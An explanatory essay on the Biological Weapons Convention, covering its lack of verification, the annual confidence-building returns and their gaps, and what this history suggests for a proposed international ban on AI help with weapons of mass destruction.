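# What the Biological Weapons Convention's Confidence-Building Measures Teach About Verifying a Ban on AI Weapons Assistance

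## A weapons ban without a means of checking it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty under which states give up biological weapons. These are living agents such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins that organisms produce, kept or used to do harm. Governments began signing the BWC in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975 as the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, but it left states free to make and store them, which the BWC forbids.

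None of the Biological Weapons Convention's 15 short articles provides for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence, by agreed procedures, on whether a state is keeping its obligations. The treaty created no inspectorate and does not require members to report on their laboratories. Since 1987 members have asked one another for annual reports, outside the treaty text, and in 2001 they failed to agree on a binding system. Governments therefore have about fifty years' experience of running a weapons ban largely on trust, in a science where nearly all the work is peaceful. That experience is relevant again because people now propose banning AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and such a ban would face much the same problems.

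Almost every state belongs to the BWC. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) web page *Biological Weapons Convention* gives 189 members, plus four states that have signed but not ratified. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) also gives 189. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. That appears to be a mistake, because *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts those two as the 188th and 189th members.

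### A test of purpose

Article I of the U.S. State Department's text of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* forbids members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

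The ban depends on the word "justification", because no organism is illegal in itself. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb, even though the contents of the flask are identical. Type and quantity can indicate purpose, and they do so well enough in extreme cases, since no vaccine trial could require tonnes of dried spores. Smaller quantities reveal very little about purpose, because microbes multiply and a state does not need to hold a large stock to be able to make one.

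The breadth was deliberate. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971), the negotiating body's account of its year, credits Sweden with the wide definition of toxins, which covers them "whatever their origin or method of production". Such wording covers things nobody had made in 1972. A later Royal Society study recommended listing some agents as examples, to help with verification, but advised against trying to list them all. A closed list would be much easier to check, but it would be out of date as soon as someone made a new agent.

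The Netherlands and Italy proposed the word "protective", which evidently made some delegations nervous, because the United States and the Soviet Union both put on record that it gave no basis for getting round the treaty and was there to allow ways of shielding people from biological agents. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the order by which President Richard Nixon ended the American weapons programme in 1969, shows how much room this leaves. It confines American work to defence but adds that this does not preclude research into those offensive aspects of biological agents that defence planners need to understand. Article I does not mention research either. A foreign inspector visiting a laboratory that did this research would find people studying how a pathogen might work as a weapon and would have to decide why they were doing it.

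Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons to anyone, or to assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organisation to acquire them. Article V commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that arise. Article VI lets a member that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Article X commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Articles III and X can conflict, because a fermenter shared for making vaccines could also be used to make weapons.

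### Why the negotiators left verification out

Until the late 1960s, governments had mostly treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first and separately. Forty years later, Robinson (2008) called the reasons for this "still not entirely clear" in *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together*. The minister in charge, Fred Mulley, had told Parliament that a biological ban would go faster. He tabled a draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969.

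The British draft had no verification system. When a member of parliament asked whether action could begin before anyone complained of a breach, Mulley replied that the nature of these weapons made it "impossible" to inspect in advance in a way that would guarantee no illicit manufacture (Hansard, 1969). That October, an official at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) explained the reasoning more fully in a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. The letter said that Britain had stated from the start that it did not think verification was possible, and that it preferred an unverified ban to no ban.

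The official thought it was hard but feasible to investigate a charge about specific people, activities and places, but impossible to establish that nobody was doing anything illegal anywhere. This distinction has lasted better than the rest of the letter's argument. The British therefore offered a procedure for complaints and no routine inspection. They did not expect much from it in cases of secret production, because the Security Council might veto an inquiry and, even if it did not, the culprits could destroy the evidence before investigators arrived. They expected more from investigations of actual use, because the pattern of an outbreak might well show what had happened and the British scheme would have exempted such investigations from the veto. The official thought the prospect of exposure would deter states from using the weapons and perhaps from acquiring them.

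The final treaty left out that last provision. Article VI sends every complaint to the Security Council, so the treaty provides for less checking than even the British had considered practical.

The letter also shows that the British were worried about countries without nuclear weapons, which might take an interest in a "poor man's bomb" if the treaty against nuclear proliferation worked. The official could not imagine the superpowers using germs on each other when they had far more effective means of destruction. But countries without nuclear weapons would not sign unless the superpowers did, and wide membership mattered more than inspection for restraining those countries.

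The United States, meanwhile, was losing interest in the weapons for its own reasons. Nixon's National Security Council spent the summer and autumn of 1969 on a policy review, which it delivered on 10 November. On 25 November Nixon unilaterally renounced all methods of biological warfare and ordered plans for disposing of the stocks. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970. Nixon explained that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, adds that he was keen on the favourable publicity. His November order also told officials to associate the United States with the principles of the British draft.

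This sequence probably explains more than the technical argument does. A government that has already decided to scrap a weapon gives up little by promising to do so, and has less reason to insist on proof that others have done the same. American diplomats more or less said so when they argued for keeping chemical weapons separate. According to the U.S. State Department, they pointed out that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and that many states kept them as a deterrent and would not disarm without reliable assurance about their rivals. Biological weapons "presented less intractable problems". States wanted more verification when giving up weapons of greater military value, and biological weapons seemed to have little. The papers on verification methods that the United States, Canada, Italy and Japan submitted in 1971 dealt with chemical weapons.

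The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons until 30 March 1971, when they proposed a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. The superpowers submitted identical texts on 5 August, and in December the General Assembly commended the resulting convention by 110 votes to none. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) attributes the agreement to a brief period of Cold War détente, and a dispute over inspections could easily have outlasted that period.

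Many governments noticed the lack of verification. In August 1970 twelve states, among them India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden, called verification important for both chemical and biological weapons and wanted it to combine national and international measures. During the 1971 talks ten delegations, including Britain's, suggested ways to strengthen the procedures for ensuring compliance. Canada and Morocco made the modest request that states notify the treaty's depositary governments about the destruction of their stocks. The final text does not require even this; the two superpowers merely called on members to give such notice. France abstained in the General Assembly partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, and then banned biological weapons by domestic law. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the convention a "sham", mainly because it omitted chemical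 weapons, and did not join until 1984.

Verification was impossible by Mulley's very demanding standard, a guarantee that no illicit manufacture is going on anywhere, and it still is. But a government can want inspections for the lesser purpose of making cheating riskier and more expensive. Like Mulley, Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, start from the fact that nobody can verify all biological research because so much of it is dual-use (usable for both peaceful and hostile purposes). They conclude that states should look for signs of risky activity and grade compliance on a scale instead of as a yes or no.

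Governments also came to have an interest in defending the claim that the BWC could not be verified, whatever its scientific merits. Robinson recounts that during the later chemical weapons talks, Britain proposed adding botulinum toxin to the list of substances under routine control, and the United States objected. One of its main private arguments was that listing the toxin might compromise the American position that the BWC was unverifiable.

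The evidence on how well the ban has worked without verification is mixed and hard to interpret. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's principal drafters, broke it on a large scale. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, notes that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the BWC a major part of the credit. That may be right, but the weapons would also have spread little if most armies did not want them, which was the condition that made an unverified treaty acceptable.

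### A ban on AI weapons assistance

AI weapons assistance is help from an AI system that makes it materially easier to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Examples include working out a production route for someone or finding the fault in a failed attempt. A ban would be an international agreement under which states prevent systems under their control from giving such help. It would not cover autonomous weapons, the drones and other machines that select their own targets, which diplomats discuss elsewhere.

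The agreement would bind states, as the BWC does, but private companies and their customers would carry out most of the conduct it covers. Governments would therefore have to use national law to extend the duty to firms that train or run AI models. Models that anyone can download and run on their own machines would be hard to cover, because it is unclear who controls them once the files have spread.

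The BWC already prohibits some AI assistance with biological weapons, but it does not cover nuclear weapons. A government that used an AI system to help another government build a biological weapon would break Article III, which forbids assistance "in any way". However, the article's wording on assistance covers only help given to states, groups of states and international organisations, not to private users. Article IV requires each member to take any necessary measures to prevent the development or acquisition of biological weapons on its territory or under its control. This arguably applies to a company whose model supplies the help, but the text does not settle how careful the company or its government has to be.

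The greater difficulty, as with Article I, is telling peaceful purposes from hostile ones. A question about how a virus passes between hosts may come from someone designing a vaccine or someone designing a weapon, and the correct answer is the same for both. A ban on the subject matter would shut out medicine, public health and a good deal of ordinary teaching. A ban on help given for hostile purposes would depend on the user's intent, which the AI system cannot observe and the user can lie about. The word "materially" in the definition, like "types and quantities" in Article I, marks off what peaceful purposes cannot explain. It is a weaker marker, because someone can find and weigh tonnes of an agent, but advice has no comparable physical quantity and the most useful piece of it might be a single sentence.

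There is now fair evidence that the concern is real, though the kind of evidence differs between general language models, which answer questions and plan work, and specialised biological design tools, which propose new genetic sequences or proteins. On design tools, CBW Events reported that the chair of the working group that BWC members set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty told delegates in August 2026 of recent cases in which researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The chair also mentioned the scientific and medical opportunities. Zakaria and Naik think a weapon could come out of a network of small laboratories with AI design tools and benchtop machines for making DNA, which is one reason they would not confine verification to the highest-security laboratories. On language models, both Anthropic and OpenAI put stronger safeguards on new models during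 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

None of this measures how much AI helps a given person, who still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. "Could not rule out" expresses uncertainty. But a company has commercial reasons to find its product harmless, so its decision to add safeguards carries more weight than a campaigner's warning.

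As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement specifically prohibits AI weapons assistance, and governments are not negotiating the text of one. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, but neither can make binding rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched during the Assembly's meetings the next month, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The BWC working group has seven topics on its agenda, including scientific developments and verification, but not an AI ban. Several proposals to regulate the most capable models are pending in the US Congress, but none is law, and none would create obligations between states.

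SIPRI reports that in 2025 the United States also encouraged other countries at the General Assembly's disarmament committee to join an American-led initiative that would use AI to monitor and enforce the BWC. The initiative might eventually help with the problem Mulley described in 1969, but it does not limit what AI systems may do for people who want weapons.

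## What the annual returns ask states to report

Diplomats call the BWC's annual exchange of reports the confidence-building measures (CBMs) and each state's yearly report a return. Governments agreed on the system in 1986 at the treaty's Second Review Conference. Review Conferences take place about every five years, and members decide by consensus. The stated aim of the CBMs was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to encourage cooperation in peaceful biology.

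The returns have a more modest aim than verification. When a government builds a high-security laboratory, its neighbours will probably wonder what goes on inside, and the annual return gives it a regular occasion to tell them before they ask. The system has no procedure for determining whether they should believe what it reports.

### How the questionnaire grew

The 1986 conference chose four subjects: high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), experts from 39 states then met in Geneva for about two weeks in spring 1987 to design the forms. They set a first deadline of 15 October that year and an annual deadline of 15 April after that. The UN Secretariat expected the member states to cover the costs,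 but they did not explicitly agree to do so.

Member states expanded the returns substantially only once, at the Third Review Conference in 1991. They added questions on biodefence (research on protection against biological weapons), past weapons programmes, national laws and vaccine factories, so they were now asking one another directly about military work. They also added a cover sheet for states with nothing to report.

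Before the 2006 conference, UNODA compiled the returns, untranslated and in six languages, into a document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages, then printed it and sent it to diplomatic missions in New York and Geneva. It had no explicit authority to chase states that had not filed. The conference created the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small office within UNODA, and told it to put the returns on a secure website and send a reminder three months before each deadline. The conference also told every member to name an official responsible for the return, which 129 had done by January 2022.

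Member states last revised the forms in 2011, mostly by cutting material. They dropped the form on contacts between scientists, removed parts of the form on outbreaks, and reworked those on laboratories and legislation. They have changed nothing since, so officials today still fill in essentially the 1991 questionnaire.

### From the ministries to Geneva

The official who prepares the return, known as the national contact point, personally knows few of the answers. All the information concerns the previous calendar year, and provincial governments or individual laboratories may hold some of it. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) suggests that the contact point gather colleagues from other ministries in January, remind them in early February and have a full draft by mid-March, which leaves a month to fill gaps. The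 guide includes sample letters to the ministries of health, agriculture and defence, and suggests searching the internet for basic facts about laboratories and publications.

Many contact points have no legal power to make anyone answer their letters. Daniel Feakes, the head of the ISU, listed this among the common obstacles when he briefed delegates in August 2025, according to the United Nations' meeting transcript, *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025). The ISU had polled about 60 contact points at a workshop in late 2024. A third of them spent more than two weeks on the return, and 42% had held the job for only a year or two. People who attend such a workshop are probably keener than average, so the poll may understate the difficulty.

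Compiling a return has some value even if no one abroad reads it. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) points out that the process lets a government check that it knows about all the relevant activity in its territory, and brings together departments that seldom discuss the treaty.

Once the draft is ready, the government decides whether to make it public or restrict it to other BWC members, who need a password to read it. Most governments restrict it. UNODA's public *CBM Report Submissions* page lists the states that have filed, but links to a return only where the government has consented. The contact point sends the return to the ISU on paper, by email or through an online platform, in any of the six UN languages. UNODA's *How to submit* page says that filing late is much better than not filing.

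The ISU then posts the return on the platform, which has offered machine translation since 2024. The ISU has no mandate to analyse what states write. It publishes basic statistics from the cover sheets, but struggles even with those because states fill in the boxes in different ways. There is no formal procedure for asking a government about a missing page or a figure that makes no sense.

### The cover sheet and the six forms

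Officials complete the cover sheet, or Form 0, last. For each subject they can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", and for the second they give the year they last reported something. Members introduced the sheet to encourage more states to take part. It saves officials effort, but readers who want the facts behind a "nothing new" entry have to find the older return. Hunger and Isla (2006), in *Toward a Stronger BTWC*, add that it is often hard to tell whether a state's newer information replaces the old or supplements it.

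Form A has two parts. In the first, states describe each of their biosafety level 4 laboratories. Level 4 is the highest grade of containment, used for organisms that cause serious disease, spread easily and usually have no effective treatment. States give each laboratory's name, address, owner, floor area and main lines of work, and indicate whether the defence ministry pays for any of the work. Hunger and Isla explain that these laboratories attract suspicion because efforts to make an agent deadlier or more transmissible would probably take place under high containment, either to protect the surroundings or to keep them secret. A state with no level 4 laboratory only indicates whether its highest level is 3 or 2.

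The second part of Form A addresses the worry that defensive research might be a cover for making weapons. States report whether they have a biodefence programme and, if so, its aims, budget, contractors and chain of command. They fill in a separate sheet for each facility that devotes a substantial share of its resources to the programme. Hunger and Isla consider this the most relevant information in the system, because if governments do work that borders on offensive research, they are most likely to do it in the name of biodefence.

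States use Form B to report outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern. A rare disease that appears next to a military laboratory may be a sign of an accident or a weapons test, and the instructions give special attention to outbreaks near the laboratories listed on Form A and to those whose cause is hard to identify. In 2011 members conceded that no universal standard exists for what counts as a departure, so each government decides for itself. Britain was unusually candid when it used the form to report foot-and-mouth disease in Surrey in August 2007, giving the suspected source as "Laboratory escape". It counted 238 animals at eight premises and no deaths, although it was slaughtering infected animals, so officials evidently left culled animals out of the death count.

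In Form C, states describe their policy on publishing biological research, presumably on the theory that a country whose scientists publish freely has less to hide. The answers can contain little detail. A Danish entry that UNODA reproduces as a model has one sentence in favour of publication and references to two documents.

A government can use Form E to show that it has made the treaty's ban binding on its own citizens, as Article IV requires. Officials fill in a yes-or-no grid on laws, regulations and other measures that prohibit the weapons, control imports and exports of dangerous organisms, and keep laboratories safe and secure. A "yes" indicates that a law exists, but not whether anyone enforces it.

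Form F covers offensive and defensive programmes since 1 January 1946. A state that once made biological weapons may still have the expertise, and possibly the stocks, and a full account of what it did and how it stopped should make its rivals less anxious. Russia used the form in 1992 to report on the Soviet programme. Britain's return that year described five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax, which it had made during the Second World War to retaliate against German livestock if necessary. It destroyed them afterwards, except for a few boxes that a laboratory kept as curiosities until 1972. Although Britain had an open government and good archives, it took another 20 years to correct this history, adding in 2012 that a review of old files had turned up experiments with other livestock diseases in 1941 and 1942. The form did not require this addition, since the work predated 1946.

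On Form G, states list the factories that make the human vaccines they license. These plants have large production capacity and staff who know how to run it, both of which a big weapons programme would also need. The entries are short. One British entry, for a plant at Porton Down, the site of Britain's wartime weapons research, gives the address and the words "Manufacturer of anthrax vaccine".

### Germany's biodefence in 2011

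UNODA's guide includes an adapted version of the biodefence pages from Germany's return for 2011. These pages show roughly the most detail a reader can hope for.

Three ministries paid for German biodefence that year. The defence ministry spent about €9.13 million, of which about 13% went to outside contractors, and the health ministry spent about €5.9 million on a centre at the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. The interior ministry's entry, "5.179 €", is ambiguous because the return uses a comma as the decimal mark in the defence figure and a point in the health figure. It almost certainly means 5,179 euros, since the money supported two workshops.

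One sheet describes the army's Institute of Microbiology in Munich and gives its latitude and longitude. The institute had 1,258 square metres of level 2 laboratories, 67 of level 3 and none of level 4. Its 65 staff comprised 41 soldiers and 24 civilians; by occupation, they were 21 scientists, 38 technicians and 6 administrators. It also reported four contractors, but the German figures don't show whether the 65 include them. Hunger and Isla had complained five years earlier that the form does not make clear whether the staff total should include contractors. The institute spent about €5 million, 40% of it on research. It worked on detecting and identifying several groups of viruses and bacteria, including the genera that contain anthrax and plague, and did no outdoor studies of biological aerosols. A list of its recent papers includes one on anthrax strains from Bulgaria.

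A foreign analyst could learn from this that the institute is small, publishes its research, and has very little space for dangerous work. If its level 3 area tripled in the next year's return, or a satellite photograph showed a large building that Germany had not listed, another government would have something specific to ask Germany about.

The return leaves other questions unanswered. The institute was developing ways to detect filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, yet it had no level 4 laboratory and described its programme as covering only the three lower risk groups. This may well be innocent, because scientists can develop a test with killed virus or copied fragments of its genes, but Germany did not explain it. A quarter of the budget went on "test and evaluation", and the return does not specify what the staff tested. They also wrote reports for the defence ministry that a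 foreign reader cannot see. The CBM system gives nobody the right to visit Munich and measure the rooms.

Even a complete and truthful return could not establish the purpose of a state's research. UNODA's guidance on Form F lists the kinds of research that belong to offensive and to defensive programmes, and both lists include studies of what makes an organism virulent, of toxins and of how microbes behave in air. UNODA distinguishes the two kinds of programme by their aim, which raises the same difficulty as Article I's reliance on purpose.

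### What the forms leave out

Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), interviewed 53 experts, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations to the BWC. Several pointed out that scientists can do much of the most consequential work on pathogens in level 2 or level 3 laboratories. A country with a level 4 laboratory need not report its level 3 laboratories unless they take part in biodefence. The Munich institute appears in the returns because it belongs to the army's programme, but a university or company doing similar work on the same bacteria in the same kind of laboratory would not have to appear.

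The forms cover private firms that own level 4 laboratories, make human vaccines or do a substantial amount of biodefence work. But biotechnology has spread far beyond these firms since 1991, and no form covers companies that make DNA to order or developers of software for designing proteins.

Floor area and staff numbers were reasonable clues when a weapons programme needed big fermenters and many technicians. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees thought them less useful now that researchers can do with small quantities what once took large-scale production. Hunger and Isla identified other gaps in 2006, including animal vaccines and military vaccination programmes. Animal vaccine plants are an odd omission, because the equipment is much the same and the British programme had been aimed at cattle. Other parts of the forms are outdated because anyone can now find outbreak reports and scientific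 papers online months before a return arrives.

It would be hard to get states to complete a longer questionnaire. Interviewees warned that listing every laboratory below level 4 could be prohibitively difficult for countries with large research sectors, and that the extra work might reduce the number of returns. Some wanted to replace room measurements with descriptions of research programmes. Descriptions would probably be more informative, but they are harder to compare from year to year and easier to write vaguely. The current working group is discussing several changes.

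### Whether states have to file

Governments disagree about whether the returns are compulsory. CBMs are usually called "politically binding", a phrase Shearer and colleagues trace to the 1986 conference. It means roughly that governments have made a commitment to one another outside the treaty. Other governments can criticize one that ignores the commitment, but it has no legal force.

The 1986 decision said that members "are to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation", which can support both the view that filing is mandatory and the view that it is voluntary. UNODA's guide relies on the first phrase to say that every member must participate. Hunger and Isla go further and describe a state that fails to file as in technical non-compliance with the BWC. But later Review Conferences only urged or called on members to file, and UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* page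 now says they "should submit" a return.

Shearer and colleagues found substantial support, including among national delegations, both for the view that filing is obligatory and for the view that it is voluntary. The best argument for an obligation is that members adopted the CBMs by consensus at Review Conferences, the same way they agree on their annual financial contributions and meeting dates, so the CBMs should have equal standing. Those who think filing is voluntary reply that the treaty does not mention CBMs and no law compels anyone to file. The first group seems to have the better argument about what governments promised in 1986, but this makes little practical difference because there is no penalty for failing to file under either view. Some interviewees wanted to make the returns legally binding to raise participation, while others would accept that only as part of a wider agreement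 that included verification.

In his 2025 briefing, Feakes told delegates that CBMs are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, and that their designers did not intend them to be used to assess compliance. Three of the six forms have "declaration" in their titles, but in arms control the word usually means a report that a treaty legally obliges a state to make, often as the starting point for inspections. Russia and Iran, which both want legally binding verification, also insisted at the meeting that CBMs could not replace it. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the returns are not detailed enough for judging compliance.

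Governments file returns to give others confidence that they are obeying the treaty, but the returns are not supposed to be used to judge compliance. Foreign ministries can still draw their own conclusions, so the restriction mainly affects the UN. It may also make states more willing to be frank. If members treated every omission as evidence of a breach, a government that found something embarrassing in its archives, as Britain did, would have a good reason not to report it.

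## Who files returns, what they leave out and who reads them

In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the BWC's members filed returns. Feakes (2023) showed delegates the yearly totals in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*. The totals start with 17 returns in 1987, from 16% of the members. The number of returns reached 52 in 1996, fell to 35 in 2003 and then rose, with a few setbacks, for two decades.

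| Year | Returns | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | 16% |
| 1991 | 43 | 36% |
| 1996 | 52 | 38% |
| 2003 | 35 | 23% |
| 2010 | 71 | 44% |
| 2016 | 83 | 48% |
| 2020 | 86 | 47% |
| 2021 | 94 | 51% |
| 2022 | 99 | 54% |
| 2023 | 106 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% |

The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from CBW Events. The count for 2025 was 102 when Feakes briefed delegates that August, according to the United Nations (2025) transcript. An ISU background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East gives a count of 108 on 12 September 2025, and the ISU expected the final total to exceed the 2024 record.

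These totals keep changing for months because late returns count. The ISU first reported 92 returns for 2021 and later 94. On 30 November 2023 it announced that the year's returns had reached 100 for the first time (BWPP 2023), and more arrived after that. Shearer and colleagues put the 2023 total at 104 instead of 106, leaving out second copies from four countries. Belgium and the United States, for instance, each file one version for the public and another for members only.

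The slump after 1996 coincided with negotiations on a binding system of reports and inspections. Some foreign ministries may have seen little point in a voluntary form that a treaty was about to replace, though we can't confirm that from the totals alone. Filing did not recover at once when the negotiations failed in 2001. Review Conferences seem to help a little. CBW Events links a small peak in 2016 to the attention that year's conference gave the subject, and the number of returns dipped again the following year.

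More states also file on time now. In 2020, only 39 of the 86 states that filed met the 15 April deadline. In 2025, 67 states met it and about 40 more had filed by mid-September. A return filed in September covers events that are between eight and twenty months old.

Nine states had filed every year up to 2023: Britain, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain and the United States. Russia's record includes returns the Soviet Union sent while running a secret weapons programme, so filing every year is weak evidence that a state is honest. About 60% of members, by contrast, had filed ten times or fewer in 37 years.

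Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) find in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that 60 of the 189 members have filed every year since 2020, 76 have filed in some years and 53 have not filed at all. Feakes gave 63 for the first group in August 2025, probably because a few more returns had arrived since the July paper that Smith and colleagues used. Eighteen of the 53 had filed before 2020, and the other 35 had never filed. The number of states that had never filed fell quickly, from 62 in 2020 to 47 at the end of 2023 and 35 in August 2025.

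### Which states are missing

Nearly every member of the European Union filed returns in all five years from 2017 to 2021, according to a table by the BWC Implementation Support Unit. China, India, Japan, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico did too. Most African members of the convention filed nothing. Morocco sent five returns, and Kenya and Nigeria sent three each, but Cameroon, Ethiopia and Ghana sent none. Small island states were also largely absent, including Fiji and Samoa in the Pacific and Barbados and Jamaica in the Caribbean.

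BWC members in the Middle East file more often than the region's politics might suggest. Of the 19 that the ISU counts there, 17 had filed at least once by September 2025, and 12 (63%) had already filed that year, slightly above the rate for the whole membership at the time. But Israel has not joined the treaty, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it, so these three states are not asked to file, even though their neighbours are probably very interested in their laboratories.

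Some missing returns matter more than others, but the yearly total counts them all equally. Nauru sent no returns between 2017 and 2021, and one would probably have been a cover sheet with every "nothing to declare" box ticked. Indonesia also sent none in those years, but it has a large state-owned vaccine maker of the kind that belongs on Form G.

Smith and colleagues attribute missing returns less to political resistance than to staff shortages, paperwork and turnover of officials. Missing returns are concentrated among small and poor states, which fits that explanation. However, the ISU has reported several times that states which rarely or never file have told it little about their reasons. The explanation also can't cover every state. Iceland, which is rich but has a small civil service, filed nothing between 2017 and 2021. North Korea also filed nothing in those years, though it runs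 a nuclear weapons programme and presumably has the staff to complete a return.

### Why more states file now

The most detailed evidence on what it takes a government to prepare a return comes from Shearer and colleagues, a team at Johns Hopkins University. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 experts from 24 countries, promising not to attribute their remarks. They coded the transcripts by theme to see which subjects came up most. They had invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, but about half of their invitations to national delegations went unanswered and 11 states declined.

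Of the 23 interviews that delegations agreed to give, 17 were with states that filed regularly and only two with states that had filed seldom or never. The study is therefore better evidence about what annoys the states that file than about what stops others from filing. It is also not entirely independent of the ISU's account, since Feakes was among the experts interviewed.

Interviewees agreed that the first return is by far the hardest. An official starting from nothing has to find out which programmes the forms cover and whom to ask. Several delegations said that in later years they update the previous year's return. The same few people often have other reports to write, including those to the World Health Organization on readiness for epidemics and to the UN Security Council under Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. Much of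 the information overlaps, but a government needs someone who knows all the reporting systems well if it is to avoid collecting the same information several times.

If the first return is the main obstacle, states that get past it should keep filing. Shearer and colleagues checked this against the record. Of 128 states that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 filed in at least half of the following years. Without the early adopters that have filed consistently since the system's first years, the figure is 54 of 90. Those rates are respectable, but they don't prove that states helped with a first return will keep filing, because a government that filed unprompted in 1998 was probably keener than one that files in 2025 after attending a workshop.

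The ISU has focused on helping states overcome that obstacle. It ran online training during the pandemic, and between 2022 and August 2025 it held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states and one non-member. Officials from 22 countries helped by explaining how they prepare their own returns. There is now an online course, and the ISU will comment on a government's draft if asked.

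Governments have also made it easier to file a first return. Under a "step-by-step" approach that Japan has promoted, a state sends whichever forms it can complete and adds others later. BWPP gives the example of a state that starts with Form E, which covers its laws, and leaves the rest for the second and third years. Members had discussed the idea before the recent surge, in 2012 and 2013, when they accepted that a "less than perfect" return would have no bad consequences for the state that sent it.

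Feakes credits the rise in filing largely to this outreach, along with greater interest among the states themselves. The ISU has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody has compared states that received training with similar states that did not. The timing does support it, since only one state filed for the first time in 2020, compared with nine in the first seven and a half months of 2025. The annual total rose by 27 between 2020 and 2024, and the number of states that had never filed fell by 27 between 2020 and August 2025. Newcomers probably account for much of the rise, although the exact match is a coincidence, because the periods differ and some newcomers will have skipped years.

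Individual governments pay for most of the training through voluntary contributions, and Feakes warned delegates that the gains could reverse if the contributions stopped. Demand for help remains high. In the ISU's poll of national contact points, 39% had only a basic knowledge of the process and needed more guidance, another 10% were uncomfortable with the task and needed a lot of help, and only 18% felt confident.

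Partial returns also make the totals harder to interpret. A state that sends one form counts as much as a state that sends all six, so the number of returns can rise while the average return contains less information. CBW Events raises a related concern that simpler forms might attract more states but be less useful to readers. One form may cover most of what a government with few laboratories has to report, while a large government may send one to appear to be taking part.

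### What returns leave out

Some returns were incomplete even before the newcomers began filing. Feakes told delegates in 2023 that some states sent a general statement with no forms, some sent only the forms on which they had something new to report, and a few still used forms that members had replaced. Cover sheets sometimes did not match the attached forms.

Many of the experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed worried about wrong or missing information in the returns. Some of these problems are innocent: officials disagree about what counts as biodefence, translators choose different words for the same term, and a short-staffed ministry may not know about a laboratory. Other gaps are deliberate, and interviewees thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything outsiders couldn't already find by other means. If they are right, the returns are least informative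 about the activities that most need explaining.

The best-known omissions were by the United States, which had filed a return every year. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret American projects in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. In the first, called Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb because it feared that such bombs were for sale. The model lacked a fuse and other parts that a working weapon would need. In the second, Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy, to find out how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real agents. The third was a plan to recreate a genetically altered strain of anthrax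 that Russian scientists had made, and to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The United States had not mentioned any of this in its returns. The Bush administration maintained that all three projects were defensive and consistent with the BWC. This is plausible because each addressed a specific threat and none produced a usable weapon. But some officials in the previous administration had objected to the bomb project, and with reason, because Article I bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use and makes no explicit exception for copies. If American satellites had found a model germ bomb and a desert fermentation plant in Iran, Washington would hardly have accepted the explanation that they were defensive.

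The forms gave officials some room to omit this work, since a temporary plant or a contractor's workshop might fall below Form A's threshold for a separate sheet. Secrecy was probably the larger reason. A full report would have shown other governments which foreign weapons the CIA was worried about and how well American defences worked. So a state that was probably not making weapons left out the work that most resembled making them. It took reporters with sources inside the government to discover the omission, which no one could have found by reading the American returns more carefully.

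The American case also makes other omissions harder to interpret. If governments routinely leave out secret defensive work, an unreported laboratory is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would be if honest states reported everything.

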